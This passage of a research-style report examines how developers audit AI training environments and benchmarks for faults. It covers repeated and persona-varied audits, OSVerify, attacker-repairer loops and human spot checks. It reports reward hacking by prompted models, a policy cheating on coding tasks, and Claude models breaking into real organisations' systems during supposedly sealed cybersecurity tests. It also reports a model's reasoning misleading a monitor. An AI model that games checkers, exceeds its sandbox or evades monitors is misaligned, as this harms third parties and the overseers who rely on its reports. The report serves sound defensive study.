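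In the worked example, a model misses 14% of 1,000 faults, including 95 of the 100 hidden ones. Suppose a second prompt lowers its miss rate to 20% on 60 of the hidden faults and makes no difference to the other 40 or to the ordinary faults. Using each prompt once would then leave 5.0% of all faults undetected, compared with 9.25% if the first prompt were used twice. Most of the undetected faults would be among the 40 hidden ones that the second prompt does not help with.

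A developer can look for useful prompts by trying them on faults that the auditor is known to have missed. If a prompt exposes a fault, the model is able to detect it. If every prompt fails, the model may still be able to detect the fault, because an untried prompt might succeed.

### Repeating the same audit

The simplest method is resampling, which means running the same audit several times and relying on the randomness in the model's output. If the runs are independent for each fault, the share that escapes n audits in the worked example is

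0.9 × 0.05ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.95ⁿ

Five audits leave 7.7% of faults undetected, and twenty leave 3.6%. Nearly all of the undetected faults are hidden faults, because three audits find almost all of the ordinary ones.

Repeated audits will probably find fewer faults than the formula predicts. The formula gives every hidden fault a fresh 5% chance of being noticed on each run, but 5% is only an average. The model might notice ten of 100 hidden faults half the time and the other ninety never. A single audit would find five faults on average in either case, so it can't distinguish between them.

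| Number of audits | Missed if the model notices each hidden fault 5% of the time | Missed if it notices ten half the time and ninety never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 9.25% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| 20 | 3.6% | 9.0% |

Repeated runs also add false alarms, as extra auditors on a panel do. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, twenty independent runs would flag 64% of sound environments at least once. Requiring a majority of runs to flag an environment would discard the rare run that detects a hidden fault.

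Experiments with proofs show both problems. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had language models judge mathematical proofs repeatedly. Rejecting any proof that failed at least one of 16 judgments threw out more than 10% of the valid proofs on two of the three test sets. They then set the number of failed judgments needed to reject a proof so that no more than 5% of valid proofs were lost. Under that limit, going from 16 to 64 judgments by the open model gpt-oss-120b changed the share of wrong proofs rejected from 41.4% to 39.7% on one set and left it at 35.6% on another. Extra judgments give a more precise estimate of how often the model rejects a proof, but they don't make it better at distinguishing wrong proofs from valid ones.

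Averaging has a similar limit. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, teams of 30 reduced the error of a single estimate by a median of only 1.0% to 2.1%, depending on the data set.

### Changing the persona or the wording

A developer can also tell the model to audit as a sceptic, a security engineer or a new user. *Social Chain of Thought* (2026) measured how correlated a model's errors on medical cases are across such personas. The table compares its results with those of two studies that changed the model instead of the persona. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of errors rise and fall together perfectly.

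| Task and source | Same model, same prompt | Same model, different persona | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical cases, Qwen-2.5-32B (*Social Chain of Thought*) | 0.690 | 0.648 | not compared |
| Medical cases, Gemma-4 (*Social Chain of Thought*) | 0.667 | 0.644 | not compared |
| Numerical estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error*) | 0.906 | not compared | 0.591 |
| Mathematics, science and general knowledge (Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*) | 0.68 | not compared | 0.52 in one family, 0.47 across families |

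Changing the persona lowered the correlation by 0.02 to 0.04, and changing the model lowered it by 0.16 to 0.32. The gap is wide, but the tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. In Liu's results, most of the drop came from switching to another model, and choosing one from a different family lowered the correlation by only a further 0.05. The same-family group consisted of three Qwen models of different sizes, so using two copies of one model would not have lowered the correlation as much.

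Liu also gives a formula that turns such correlations into joint error rates. It assumes that the chance of an error varies smoothly from item to item (following a beta distribution). For n audits with miss rate m and correlation ρ, let k = 1/ρ − 1. The share of faults that every audit misses is then the product of

(mk + j) / (k + j)

for j from 0 to n − 1. With the 14% miss rate, five audits by one model would leave 6.8% of faults, five by different models in one family 4.0%, and five by models from different families 3.3%. These are illustrations, since Liu measured errors in answering questions and not in finding faults. The smoothness assumption is also generous. In the case where the model never notices ninety of the hidden faults, the correlation between two runs is only 0.62, yet 9.0% of faults survive five audits.

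Personas can differ more than these averages suggest. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), one model checked claims against evidence as an advocate, a domain expert and a sceptic. The advocate's and the expert's errors were strongly correlated on all six data sets (0.67 to 0.93). The correlation between the sceptic's errors and the advocate's ranged from 0.29 to 0.98, depending on the data set. A low correlation doesn't show that the sceptic was right where the advocate was wrong, because a persona that rejects more claims will also make different mistakes.

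More distinct personas can also be less accurate. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) compared two sets of personas that judged how similar stories were. The more distinct personas had less correlated errors (0.388 against 0.461) but were individually less accurate, and the two sets' majority votes were about equally accurate.

Rewording every auditor's prompt in the same way does not fix their correlated errors. When *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* did this with its nine models, the panel was still equivalent to about two independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

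Three other studies are more favourable to varied prompting:

- *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) had one model write three interpretations of a yes-or-no question, answer each, and take a majority vote. This often beat a vote among three different models that all answered the same interpretation.
- *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that combining one model's judgments under five rewordings was more reliable than combining different models' judgments under one wording. The paper warns that its method treats the five judgments as independent, which they may not be.
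- *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) gave one model 12 prompts, each aimed at a different aspect of a proof. They worked better together than the best single prompt used 12 times. Merging all 12 into one long prompt worked about as well as the basic prompt.

These results and those of the persona studies can both be right, because these studies measured the quality of the combined verdict, while the persona studies measured how alike the errors were. If a model's answer depends on the wording of the prompt, combining its answers to several wordings removes some of its mistakes, but not the ones it makes under all of them. The prompts also differed, since a persona changes who the model is supposed to be, while the proof prompts changed what it looked for, much like the separate jobs of the GPT-4 checkers in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*.

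For the download environment, writing out several interpretations is the most promising of these methods, provided the developer reads them all. A majority vote would select the three-request interpretation again if two of the three contained it. Changing the environment's style or hiding its author would not supply the missing interpretation.

### Splitting the search for errors from their validation

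Nie and colleagues' own method, OSVerify, came out in October 2026. It is based on the idea that confirming a specific error is easier than discovering one, so it divides an audit into two jobs, both normally done by the same model. A proposer reads the whole proof, then splits it into smaller parts and looks for errors in each, with the full proof still in view. A validator receives one proposed error at a time and judges 16 times whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The proof's score is the highest share of "serious" votes for any one error, and OSVerify rejects the proof if that score reaches a threshold.

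The paper reports the benefit partly as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Gorbett and Jana also used to score their warning signs. AUROC is the chance of ranking a faulty item as more suspicious than a sound one. For gpt-oss-120b on research-level mathematics, it was 0.68 when the model judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors.

The first figure comes from ranking 94 proofs that people labeled, while the second comes from ranking only errors that the proposer had already suggested, with labels from GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model. An error that the proposer overlooked lowers the first figure but cannot affect the second. A fairer comparison is the share of wrong proofs that each method rejects while rejecting at most 5% of valid proofs.

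| Test set | 16 votes on the whole proof | OSVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 69.2% | 84.7% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 35.9% | 58.0% |

OSVerify makes more calls to the model than voting does, but under the 5% limit it also did better on FirstProof-Eval when both methods used the same amount of text. Nie and colleagues chose the table's thresholds using the test proofs themselves, which makes both methods look better than they are. When they instead set the thresholds on separate valid Putnam proofs, aiming to reject at most 10% of valid proofs, OSVerify still rejected 47 of 58 wrong proofs, compared with 17 for voting.

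The model could therefore recognise many of the errors it had missed in whole proofs once something pointed to them. This is consistent with a case from real research, in which OSVerify, running on a closed frontier model, reported a mistake in a draft number-theory paper that human reviewers and 12 rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5 and a GPT-6 Astra model had missed. Those rounds already included two model families, so changing the procedure helped where changing the model had not.

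Still, 42% of the wrong research-level proofs passed. On Hard2Verify, training the validator didn't help, because it already confirmed nearly everything the proposer could supply. Splitting proofs into smaller pieces raised detection, but most of the gain came by the second level of splitting. Either the proposer or the validator can also miss an error that comes from a shared misreading. Even if the proposer suggests that "retry up to three times" allows four requests, a validator that reads the phrase as allowing only three may dismiss the error as imaginary.

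*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Nie et al., 2026) tested six combinations of proposers and auditors, but did not make model family the variable in this comparison. A Gemma auditor shared no fewer errors with the main Qwen judge than a Qwen auditor did. The largest improvement over that judge, 10.0 points, came from pairing large Qwen proposers with a smaller Qwen auditor, while using the smaller model for every role gained 3.0 points. The paper attributes the difference to combining a model that tends to avoid committing to a verdict with one that commits more readily. With so few combinations tested, this result is only a lead to follow up.

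### Attackers and repairers

A model can also look for faults by trying to earn the reward dishonestly. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, tested 1,968 tasks from five collections of terminal tasks this way. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were given each task's instruction and told to pass without doing the work, but could not read the checker's code. A model judge classified three-quarters of the 4,848 passing attempts as hacks and the rest as honest solutions. The hacks covered 323 tasks, or 16%. The researchers checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no false positives.

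*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, restates the result as 409 hackable environments out of 1,860 (22%), from the same attacks. The figure probably changed because the teams differed in how they counted tasks that appear in several collections. Either count is a minimum, since it includes only the weaknesses that three models found without seeing the checker.

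Both teams then built loops that repair the flaws an attacker finds. The attacker, which can now read the checker's code, looks for a way to pass without doing the task. The repairer changes the checker to block the attack, and further tests confirm that honest solutions still pass. The attacker then tries again on the repaired checker.

| | Zhong and colleagues (June 2026) | Zeng and colleagues (October 2026) |
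|---|---|---|
| Attacker and repairer | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna or Terra |
| Test that honest work still passes | A Gemini 3 Flash solver, or the reference solution | Review of the repair, replay of known solutions, and a new solver |
| Models that attacked the finished checker | Gemini 3.1 Pro and, on one collection, Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| What counted as a successful attack | Earning the reward, with a model judge as a separate check | Earning the reward, and GPT-5.6 Sol judging it a hack |

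One model therefore attacked and repaired in each loop, and stronger models, some from other families, tested the result, so the October study is a partial test of family blind spots. If GPT-5.6 Luna missed weaknesses that Claude and Gemini tend to find, its repairs should have stopped attacks by Sol, which is in the same family, more often than attacks by Claude and Gemini. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. The starting rates were measured after the researchers had moved each checker into a separate sandbox but before the loop began.

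| Test attacker | Without the checker's code | With the checker's code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.9% → 7.8% | 89.9% → 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.1% → 12.1% | 96.1% → 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.9% → 8.2% | 78.4% → 40.2% |

Without the code, attacks by all three models became about 60% less successful. With the code, Gemini's success fell by 49%, Sol's by 45% and Opus's by 34%. Repairs by a GPT model therefore worked about as well against Gemini as against Sol, another GPT model. Opus's success may have fallen less because it was the strongest attacker. The test could not reveal weaknesses that all three families overlook, and a GPT model decided which attacks counted.

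Showing the attacker the checker's code made a larger difference. When the attacker inside the loop could read the code, Opus 5 later succeeded in 63.1% of its own attacks with the code. When Zeng and colleagues withheld the code from the attacker inside the loop, that rate was 91.2%. In the earlier study, 49 attacks without the code on one task all missed a weakness that Gemini 3 Flash exploited twice when it could read the code. Attacking again after each repair also helped. Even the best result from collecting up to 15 successful attacks and then making one repair left Opus succeeding in 72.5% of its attacks.

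Later rounds of the loop helped less. Opus's success rate with the code fell from 96.1% to 76.8% in the first two rounds, but only from 67.0% to 63.1% in the last five. The full run cost an estimated $1.45 per task in model fees, so a developer could afford many more rounds, but the slowing decline gives little reason to expect that they would eliminate Opus's remaining successes.

Repairs can also make a checker too strict. Opus's success rate on legitimate attempts fell from 93.1% to 71.2% without any of the three tests for honest work, but ended at 91.2% with them. On one task, a repaired checker accepted all 11 known solutions but would have rejected a new, equally valid one that the new solver happened to write.

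A more expensive approach is to train the attacker and auditor instead of prompting them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this for reward models, which are trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer. The attacker and the policy started as copies of the same model. The auditor was a small classifier that read the reward model's internal activity and reduced the reward for suspicious answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, the policy cheated on 56.9% of coding tasks when trained on the ordinary reward, 40.6% when trained on the average of several reward models, and 18.4% when the auditor intervened. According to the paper, comparing reward models works poorly when all of them have learned the same biases from their data.

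### What running an attack can confirm

An attack has an advantage over a written opinion because the developer can run it. If the checker awards the submission full reward, that shows the checker accepts it, regardless of any model's assessment, including that of a second model with the same blind spots as the first.

Both teams needed a judge to decide whether a submission deserved to fail, because running the attack does not show this. In the first audit, a quarter of the passing attempts turned out to be honest work. Where a trusted solution exists, the developer can run it alongside the submission and compare their behaviour, as Rajan did with coding tasks. Otherwise, the verdict again depends on how a person or model interprets the instruction.

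Running attacks also cannot reveal an attack that nobody has proposed. After Zhong and colleagues repaired Terminal Bench checkers, the success rate of attacks that Gemini 3.1 Pro devised itself fell from 39% to 17%, but the rate for attack strategies that people had published fell only from 50% to 39%. They observe that some of the published strategies required creative leaps that current agents miss. Isolating the checker offers some protection because it blocks a whole class of attacks without anyone having to think of each one. In the October study, this step alone cut Opus 5's success rate without the code from 69.9% to 30.1%.

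Such a loop would leave the download environment unchanged, because an attacker, judge and solver that share the misreading would all treat a program that sends three requests as a legitimate solution. The collection of known solutions would not expose the error either, since it would contain only programs that had passed the original tests.

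## Human spot checks

Using an auditor from another model family, or giving the same model a new prompt, still leaves a language model checking a language model's work. People can apply a standard that doesn't come from the models, but what they achieve depends on which environments they see. Some reviewers remove false alarms by deciding which of the auditor's flags point to real faults. Others review a random sample of the environments that the auditor approved, and only this kind of review can show what the auditor missed.

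Suppose a developer has 10,000 environments, and 1,000 of them contain one fault each. The auditor from the worked example misses 14% of faults, so it flags 860 of the faulty environments. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also flags 450 sound ones. Adjudicators who make no mistakes clear the 450 and send the 860 for repair, but they never see the other 140 faulty environments, which make up about 1.5% of the 9,140 that the developer approves. A random sample of 300 approved environments would contain four or five faulty ones on average, and about three of those would have a hidden fault. The developer could then use the misses found in the sample to compare other auditors and prompts.

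Adjudicators can also let faults through. If they wrongly dismiss 10% of the correct flags, another 86 faulty environments go into training, for a total of 226. This mistake is easy to make when most flags are false. If only 100 of the 10,000 environments were faulty, the same auditor would raise 86 correct flags and 495 false ones, and an adjudicator who had just dismissed five false flags in a row might check the next one less carefully.

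### How many reviews it takes

If a share p of the approved environments is faulty, the chance that n random reviews include none of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of environments are faulty, a random sample of 300 has a 4.9% chance of containing no faulty ones. A developer whose reviewers find no faults in 300 random environments can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. For n reviews that find no faults, the limit is roughly 3/n, so 100 reviews would give a limit of about 3%. Zhong and colleagues checked 49 hackable tasks by hand and found no false positives. By the same arithmetic, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 6%, even if those 49 were typical.

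The formula also gives the number of reviews needed to see a rare fault at least once. If 0.1% of environments have a fault, it takes about 3,000 reviews to have a 95% chance of seeing it. With 300 reviews, the chance is 26%.

These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every fault they encounter. If they recognise half, 300 clean reviews show only that the rate is below about 2%, and finding the rare fault takes about 6,000 reviews. If they all read "retry up to three times" the same way the builder did, no number of reviews will reveal the error.

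Random review works best on faults that a builder repeats. If a builder misread the same phrase in 160 of 10,000 environments, 300 random reviews would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. A reviewer who recognised the error could then search the other environments for that phrase. For example, Wu and colleagues' review of 150 synthetic tasks exposed one recurring fault that a simple filter could then remove.

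A recent repair of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 public coding tasks, gives a rough idea of the time and money that human review takes. Rajan reports that it took 404 engineer-hours, or 33 minutes per task, including the repairs. At that pace, one person would need about four working weeks for 300 reviews and most of a year for 3,000. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, each review costs about $55. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that a developer spends about $2,400 per task on computing during training, so a few hundred reviews are cheap by comparison. Finding enough capable reviewers may be harder than paying for them, though one founder told Barber and Denain that experts are fairly easy to find, but that managing them and controlling the quality of their work is hard.

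### Choosing which environments to review

Reviewers find more faults if they look where faults are likely. One sign of a likely fault is disagreement, as when the developer approved an environment that one of two auditors had flagged. However, a sample chosen this way doesn't represent all the approved environments, so the developer has to correct for that when estimating the overall fault rate.

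In an invented example, two auditors disagree about 1,000 of 10,000 approved environments, and 10% of those 1,000 are faulty. They agree that the other 9,000 are sound, but 0.5% of those are faulty. The overall fault rate is 1.45%. The table compares three ways to allocate 300 reviews.

| | Random | 100 disagreements, 200 agreements | 270 disagreements, 30 agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found, on average | 4.4 | 11 | 27 |
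| Standard error of the estimated overall rate | 0.7 points | 0.5 points | 1.2 points |
| Upper limit on the rate among agreements, if reviewers find no faults there | 1.1% | 1.5% | 9.5% |

To estimate the overall rate from a weighted sample, the developer weights each fault by the inverse of its chance of selection. In the last column, a fault found among the disagreements counts as 3.7 environments, and one found among the agreements counts as 300. Reviewers usually find no faults among the 30 agreements, which gives an estimate of about 1.0%. If they find one, the estimate rises to about 4.0%. Moderate weighting, as in the middle column, finds more faults than random sampling and also gives a better estimate.

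Heavy weighting is especially risky when auditors are related, because a shared blind spot makes them agree. The faults it hides are therefore in the 9,000 environments that get very few human checks under heavy weighting.

Developers can also weight the sample by reward. Environments where the policy's reward is very high or has jumped suddenly are a good place to look for exploits and lax checkers. The download environment would be among them if the policy shared the misreading. An over-strict checker produces low reward because it keeps failing a policy that does the task correctly, so a sample of only high-reward environments would miss it.

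Reviewers can sample the policy's attempts instead of whole environments. In Moya and colleagues' digit task, checking a random quarter of the accepted answers was enough to prevent the collapse in correctness, but the checks contained no errors.

### Anthropic's backlog and its transcript scans

Human adjudication can become a bottleneck. Anthropic had a backlog in spring 2026 because a person had to rule on every flag, and reward hacks and misconfigurations were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. Anthropic also found that some training runs had accidentally used the model's private reasoning as training material, which could teach a model to hide its thinking.

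During the month-long freeze, which began in April, the company rebuilt the software behind its environments. It required rewards and environments to follow an agreed specification, and asked owners to test and repair their environments. It also flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after they were repaired and recertified.

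If those flags were correct, the 10% is a minimum, because it excludes faults that nobody flagged. Anthropic acknowledges that it misses some flawed environments, but does not estimate how many or mention reviewing a random sample of the environments that passed. Owners who test their own environments may also miss faults that an outside reviewer would catch.

In some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. In response, Anthropic has tightened the criteria for dismissing a flag. A second person could also recheck a random sample of dismissed flags to measure how often reviewers dismiss correct ones.

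A separate search at Anthropic missed an incident for a different reason. In July 2026 the company reviewed 141,006 test runs for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off. The review found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In September the company disclosed a fourth, which had happened in January.

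The first scan missed the fourth incident because it never covered the transcript. Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search its records so that it could disclose the incidents quickly, and the agents missed a whole set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found the incident when they scanned the set. A better auditor or more human reviewers would not have helped with the first scan, because the transcript was not among those they would have sampled. A developer that samples environments faces the same risk if its list of approved environments is incomplete.

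Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. It would have missed any incident that left none of those signs, and a Claude model was again judging the work of Claude models.

Random sampling can estimate how common ordinary faults are, but finding a handful of severe cases takes a targeted search like this one. The four incidents involved seven test runs, and a random sample would have needed more than 160 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of including even one of those runs.

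### Faults that expert reviewers missed

Experts can also overlook faults in tasks they examine one by one. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers check problems from an older coding benchmark. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the 500. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they raised. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

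The largest group, 35.5% of the 138, had tests that required details the description never mentioned. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses another name fails immediately. Another 18.8% had tests for additional features. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a code change that fixed three, and models that fixed the described bug failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

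The 59.4% covers only the 138 problems that OpenAI chose because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Selecting problems by low reward in this way favours those with over-strict tests. The 82 faulty problems are 16% of the full 500, but that would be the overall rate only if the other 362 had no faults. Rajan's attacks on the same benchmark found tests that accept wrong fixes, which suggests that there are faults among the 362 as well.

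The audit shows that flawed tasks passed three expert reviews, but it doesn't show why. The experts may have shared a blind spot, for instance by reading each description with the official fix in mind, or they may have missed different things by chance. The second group had an advantage because o3's failures had already flagged the suspicious problems.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and marked 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30%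 of the benchmark is broken.

The engineers marked low-coverage tests, which can accept incomplete work, as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents and the researcher. That was the largest difference between the two reviews. The engineers may have caught faults that the agents missed, or they may have applied a stricter standard.

Both reviews judged only tasks that the filter had flagged. Nobody in the audit reviewed the 445 tasks that it passed, so the estimate counts all of them as sound. If 10% of them were broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to 40%. If the engineers had also reviewed a random 60 of the 445 and found nothing wrong, they could have concluded that less than about 5% of the 445 were broken.

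The later repair of SWE-bench Pro suggests that the filter missed many faults. Rajan reports that engineers repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), although some repairs may have addressed faults too minor for OpenAI to count. After that work, Rajan used only single-attempt attacks on 100 sampled tasks and found that the tests still accepted a wrong fix in 23 of them. A repair of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, also included human approval, but it fixed none of the four wrong passes that Rajan's model reviewers had found.

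### How a model's explanation affects the reviewer

Reviewers often see an environment together with a model's account of it, such as the builder's comments or the auditor's reasons for approving it. This account can help reviewers find the relevant evidence, but if it is mistaken, they may adopt the model's misreading, and their verdict is then no longer an independent check.

Experiments have found both effects. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) had people answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. People who saw the model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones. Both figures were the highest of any form of help tested, and only this group did better than the model alone. Explanations therefore improved people's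 judgment overall, but they still missed more than half of the model's errors.

People's ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to how well it helps them catch faults. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) rated advice with explanations as more helpful than advice without them, and some used the explanations to spot errors in the model's logic. But participants reported using the explanations less often when the model was wrong (48.1% of the time) than when it was right (55.5%).

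Two studies of code review are closer to the work of checking environments. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), reviewers mostly based their decisions on readability and correctness, and only 3.4% of the reasons they gave concerned the AI. Some openly deferred to it, and one wrote of following "the argumentation and recommendation of the AI". But people may not notice or report such influence, so the 3.4% could be too low.

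A label can change what reviewers look for. In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 12 participants (37.5%) applied different criteria to code labelled as written by a language model. Those with more trust in AI expected fewer logical errors and focused on style and consistency, while those with less trust looked for faulty logic. A trusting reviewer could therefore spend time checking that the download environment's tests are neat and never count the requests.

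Language models are open to the same influence. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) had 14 models judge answers with and without a plausible explanation. With an explanation, the judges rejected right answers about 11 percentage points less often, but they also rejected wrong answers less often by a similar amount. Most became more willing to accept answers in general without getting better at telling right from wrong. Text that looked like an explanation but had no relevant content did not have this effect, so the judges were responding to what the explanations said.

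In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that account and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September, after further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and that the company should not have made such strong claims from the model's statements alone. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence by itself, they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the evidence came from real systems after only about 1% of its actions.

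The same reasoning misled an automated monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions with the reasoning included and about half when Anthropic left only the actions and their results. Removing the reasoning doesn't always help, though. In another of the incidents, the monitor flagged a problem only because the model had written down the harm it was causing, and it flagged nothing from the actions alone.

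A reviewer can judge the evidence first and read the model's account afterwards. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, engineers formed a view from the task, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automated analysis. OpenAI did not compare this with showing them the analysis first, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

When checking environments, the reviewer could also postpone looking at the tests and the reference solution. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees describes a "blind solve", in which a second person attempts a task that models always fail, to find out whether it is possible. The same method could reveal a misreading in a task that models always pass. A person who wrote the download program from the documentation alone, and understood it to allow four requests, would fail the test and expose the fault. But if a contractor gave the job to a language model,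 the developer would get another model audit instead of the human check it paid for.
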